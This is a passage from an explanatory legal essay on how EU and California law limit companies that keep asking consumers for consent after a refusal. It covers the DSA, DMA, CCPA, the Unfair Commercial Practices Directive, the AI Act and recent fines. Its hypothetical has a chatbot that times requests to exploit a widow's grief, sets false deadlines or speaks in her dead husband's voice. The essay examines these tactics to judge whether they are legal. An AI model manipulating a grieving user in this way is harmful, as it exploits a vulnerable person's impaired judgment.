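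| California's privacy law | Businesses above certain thresholds | 12 months after an opt-out | Yes, for selling or sharing data and some uses of sensitive data |
| EU Unfair Commercial Practices Directive | Anyone trading with consumers | No "persistent and unwanted" solicitations | Yes, if it acts for a business |

Article 25 of the Digital Services Act forbids platforms from designing interfaces that deceive or manipulate users or otherwise impair their free choice. Under the article, the Commission may issue guidance on repeated requests for a choice the user has already made. But the article does not apply to practices that the GDPR or the consumer directive already covers, and one or both usually cover a company's request for consent to use a customer's personal data. Article 25 would therefore do little for the widow even if the chatbot were part of a social network. More generally,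 DSA Observatory (2026) argues that the Act's scope and enforcement are not enough to prevent harmful design.

The Digital Markets Act sets a more exact limit. It applies when a gatekeeper such as Meta or Alphabet asks for consent, for example to combine someone's data across services or to use data from other companies' sites for advertising. After a refusal or withdrawal, the gatekeeper may not repeat the request for the same purpose more than once within a year. Read literally, that allows one repeat, which could come the next evening. A start-up that makes likenesses of the dead is not a gatekeeper, so the limit does not apply to it.

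In California, if a person tells a business not to sell or share her data, or to limit its use of her sensitive data, the business must wait at least 12 months before asking her to change her mind. The rule applies once she gives that instruction, so a company might argue that closing a pop-up or turning down a broader offer doesn't trigger it.

Such limits could greatly reduce the chance that the invented woman, who has a 2% chance of agreeing to each request, ever says yes. She would have a 99.9% chance of agreeing at least once if a company asked her every night for a year, but about an 18% chance if it asked once a year for ten years. But neither limit controls which day the company chooses. If a Californian widow opted out on the day her husband died, the company could lawfully ask again on the first anniversary of his death.

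The oldest European rule, the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, may be the most useful. It forbids aggressive practices that use harassment, coercion or undue influence to impair a consumer's freedom of choice. To decide whether a practice is aggressive, a court must consider whether the trader knowingly exploited a specific misfortune grave enough to impair the consumer's judgment. That describes a recent death far better than anything in point (b), and the person need not belong to any group. As the European Commission notes, consumer law also lacks the AI Act's threshold of significant harm. SciencesPo's DIGILAW Clinique and BEUC think the directive's outdated approach makes it weak in digital markets. That is a fair criticism of much of the directive, but the provision on misfortune suits this case well.

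### What the EU may change

In November 2025 the Commission proposed new rules for the cookie banners that ask website visitors to accept tracking. Visitors could refuse with one click, and the site could not ask again for the same purpose for at least six months. If the woman with a 2% chance of agreeing to each request were asked every six months, she would get twenty requests in ten years and have about a 33% chance of agreeing at least once. The proposal concerns access to information on people's devices, so it would not cover a chatbot's request to erase recordings on the company's own server.

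A year later, on 11 November 2026, the Commission proposed a larger reform, the Digital Fairness Act. It would repeal the 2005 directive, re-enact its substance as a regulation that applies directly in every member state, and add nearly twenty new obligations, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). A separate directive in the same package would amend the ePrivacy Directive, the source of cookie banners. Parliament and the Council have yet to take positions on either proposal.

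The EU's draft would ban dark patterns, meaning designs that push people into decisions they might not otherwise make. Fines for cross-border abuses could reach 6% of global turnover (The Brussels Times' *EU unveils plan to ban dark patterns and addictive digital designs* (2026)).

The draft also addresses AI agents that act on people's behalf. In *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) welcome many of the draft's ideas but leave open whether it would protect consumers well enough from such agents. In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, written for a digital rights group, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) objects that the draft leaves too much of the work to users, which matters especially for someone in acute grief.

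### Enforcement so far

The AI Act's bans have applied since 2 February 2025 (Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*), but the rules for enforcing them took effect only on 2 August 2026. Before then, member states told the Commission they had too little practical experience to judge whether the list of bans needed changing. Four months is a short time to investigate and decide a disputed case, so the guidelines still show better than any record of penalties what points (a) and (b) mean.

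Authorities have used related laws more. In May 2025 Italy's data protection authority fined Replika's maker €5 million for processing users' data without identifying a legal basis, having an inadequate privacy policy and failing to check users' ages properly. Meta offered European users a choice between paying for its services and consenting to tracking. The offer drew attention from consumer, data protection and platform regulators at once, according to the law firm Goodwin (2025). In April 2025 the European Commission fined Meta €200 million over the offer under Article 5(2) of the Digital Markets Act, in a decision that concerned whether users had a real choice, not how often Meta asked.

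In December 2025, the European Commission issued its first fine under the Digital Services Act, €120 million against X, partly for the deceptive design of its blue tick, which users could buy without a meaningful identity check. In California, the health website Healthline agreed in July 2025 to pay $1.55 million, partly because its opt-outs had not worked. Neither case was based on a company asking again after a refusal.

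### One request, made twice

Suppose the company's chatbot asks the accountant for its three permissions at nine on Monday morning. She refuses, and it asks again on Tuesday evening.

Some versions of this would clearly be unlawful. If the chatbot tries to hurry her into accepting by falsely saying that the offer ends at midnight, that breaks consumer law even if she suffers no harm. The company also cannot obtain permanent consent to use her half of the couple's messages, because the GDPR lets her withdraw consent whatever the contract says. If a gatekeeper asked on Monday for consent that Article 5(2) covers, Tuesday's request might be its one permitted repeat, but a third request on Wednesday would be illegal. In California, if her refusal on Monday was an opt-out, asking again on Tuesday to sell her data would be unlawful.

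Tuesday's message is probably unlawful too if the company timed it to exploit her grief and used its control of the only recordings to pressure her. The company knows of a specific misfortune that plainly affects her judgment, and she has already said no. It would argue that a polite question isn't pressure. A court would have to consider the wording and what she thought would happen to the recordings if she refused again.

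It is more doubtful that the company has broken the AI Act. If it secretly used her messages to pick the hour when she was most likely to give in, it probably used a manipulative technique. She would still need to show that the technique appreciably impaired her ability to make an informed decision and was likely to cause significant harm. If she refuses again, the case is harder to make. It is still possible, because an authority can act against a system that is likely to harm people before it does so.

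It is also doubtful whether two messages count as persistent. In a 2021 case about advertisements placed in email inboxes, the Court of Justice held that the advertisements must be frequent and regular enough to qualify, but it gave no number. The company might instead have a trial version of the likeness ask the widow in her husband's voice. The guidelines list a chatbot impersonating a relative as an example of deception, but the widow would know that it was not her husband. A court would have to decide whether a voice can be manipulative when the listener knows it is artificial.

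The company would probably be within the law if it sent one accurate message on Tuesday that used no hidden profile of her, set no deadline and told her that the recordings were safe whatever she answered. Its legal position would be stronger if it had also changed the terms, for example by offering the likeness without erasing anything. Each further evening it asked would make it easier to call the requests persistent. But current EU law does not specify when it has to stop asking, unless the company is a gatekeeper asking for one of the uses in Article 5(2).
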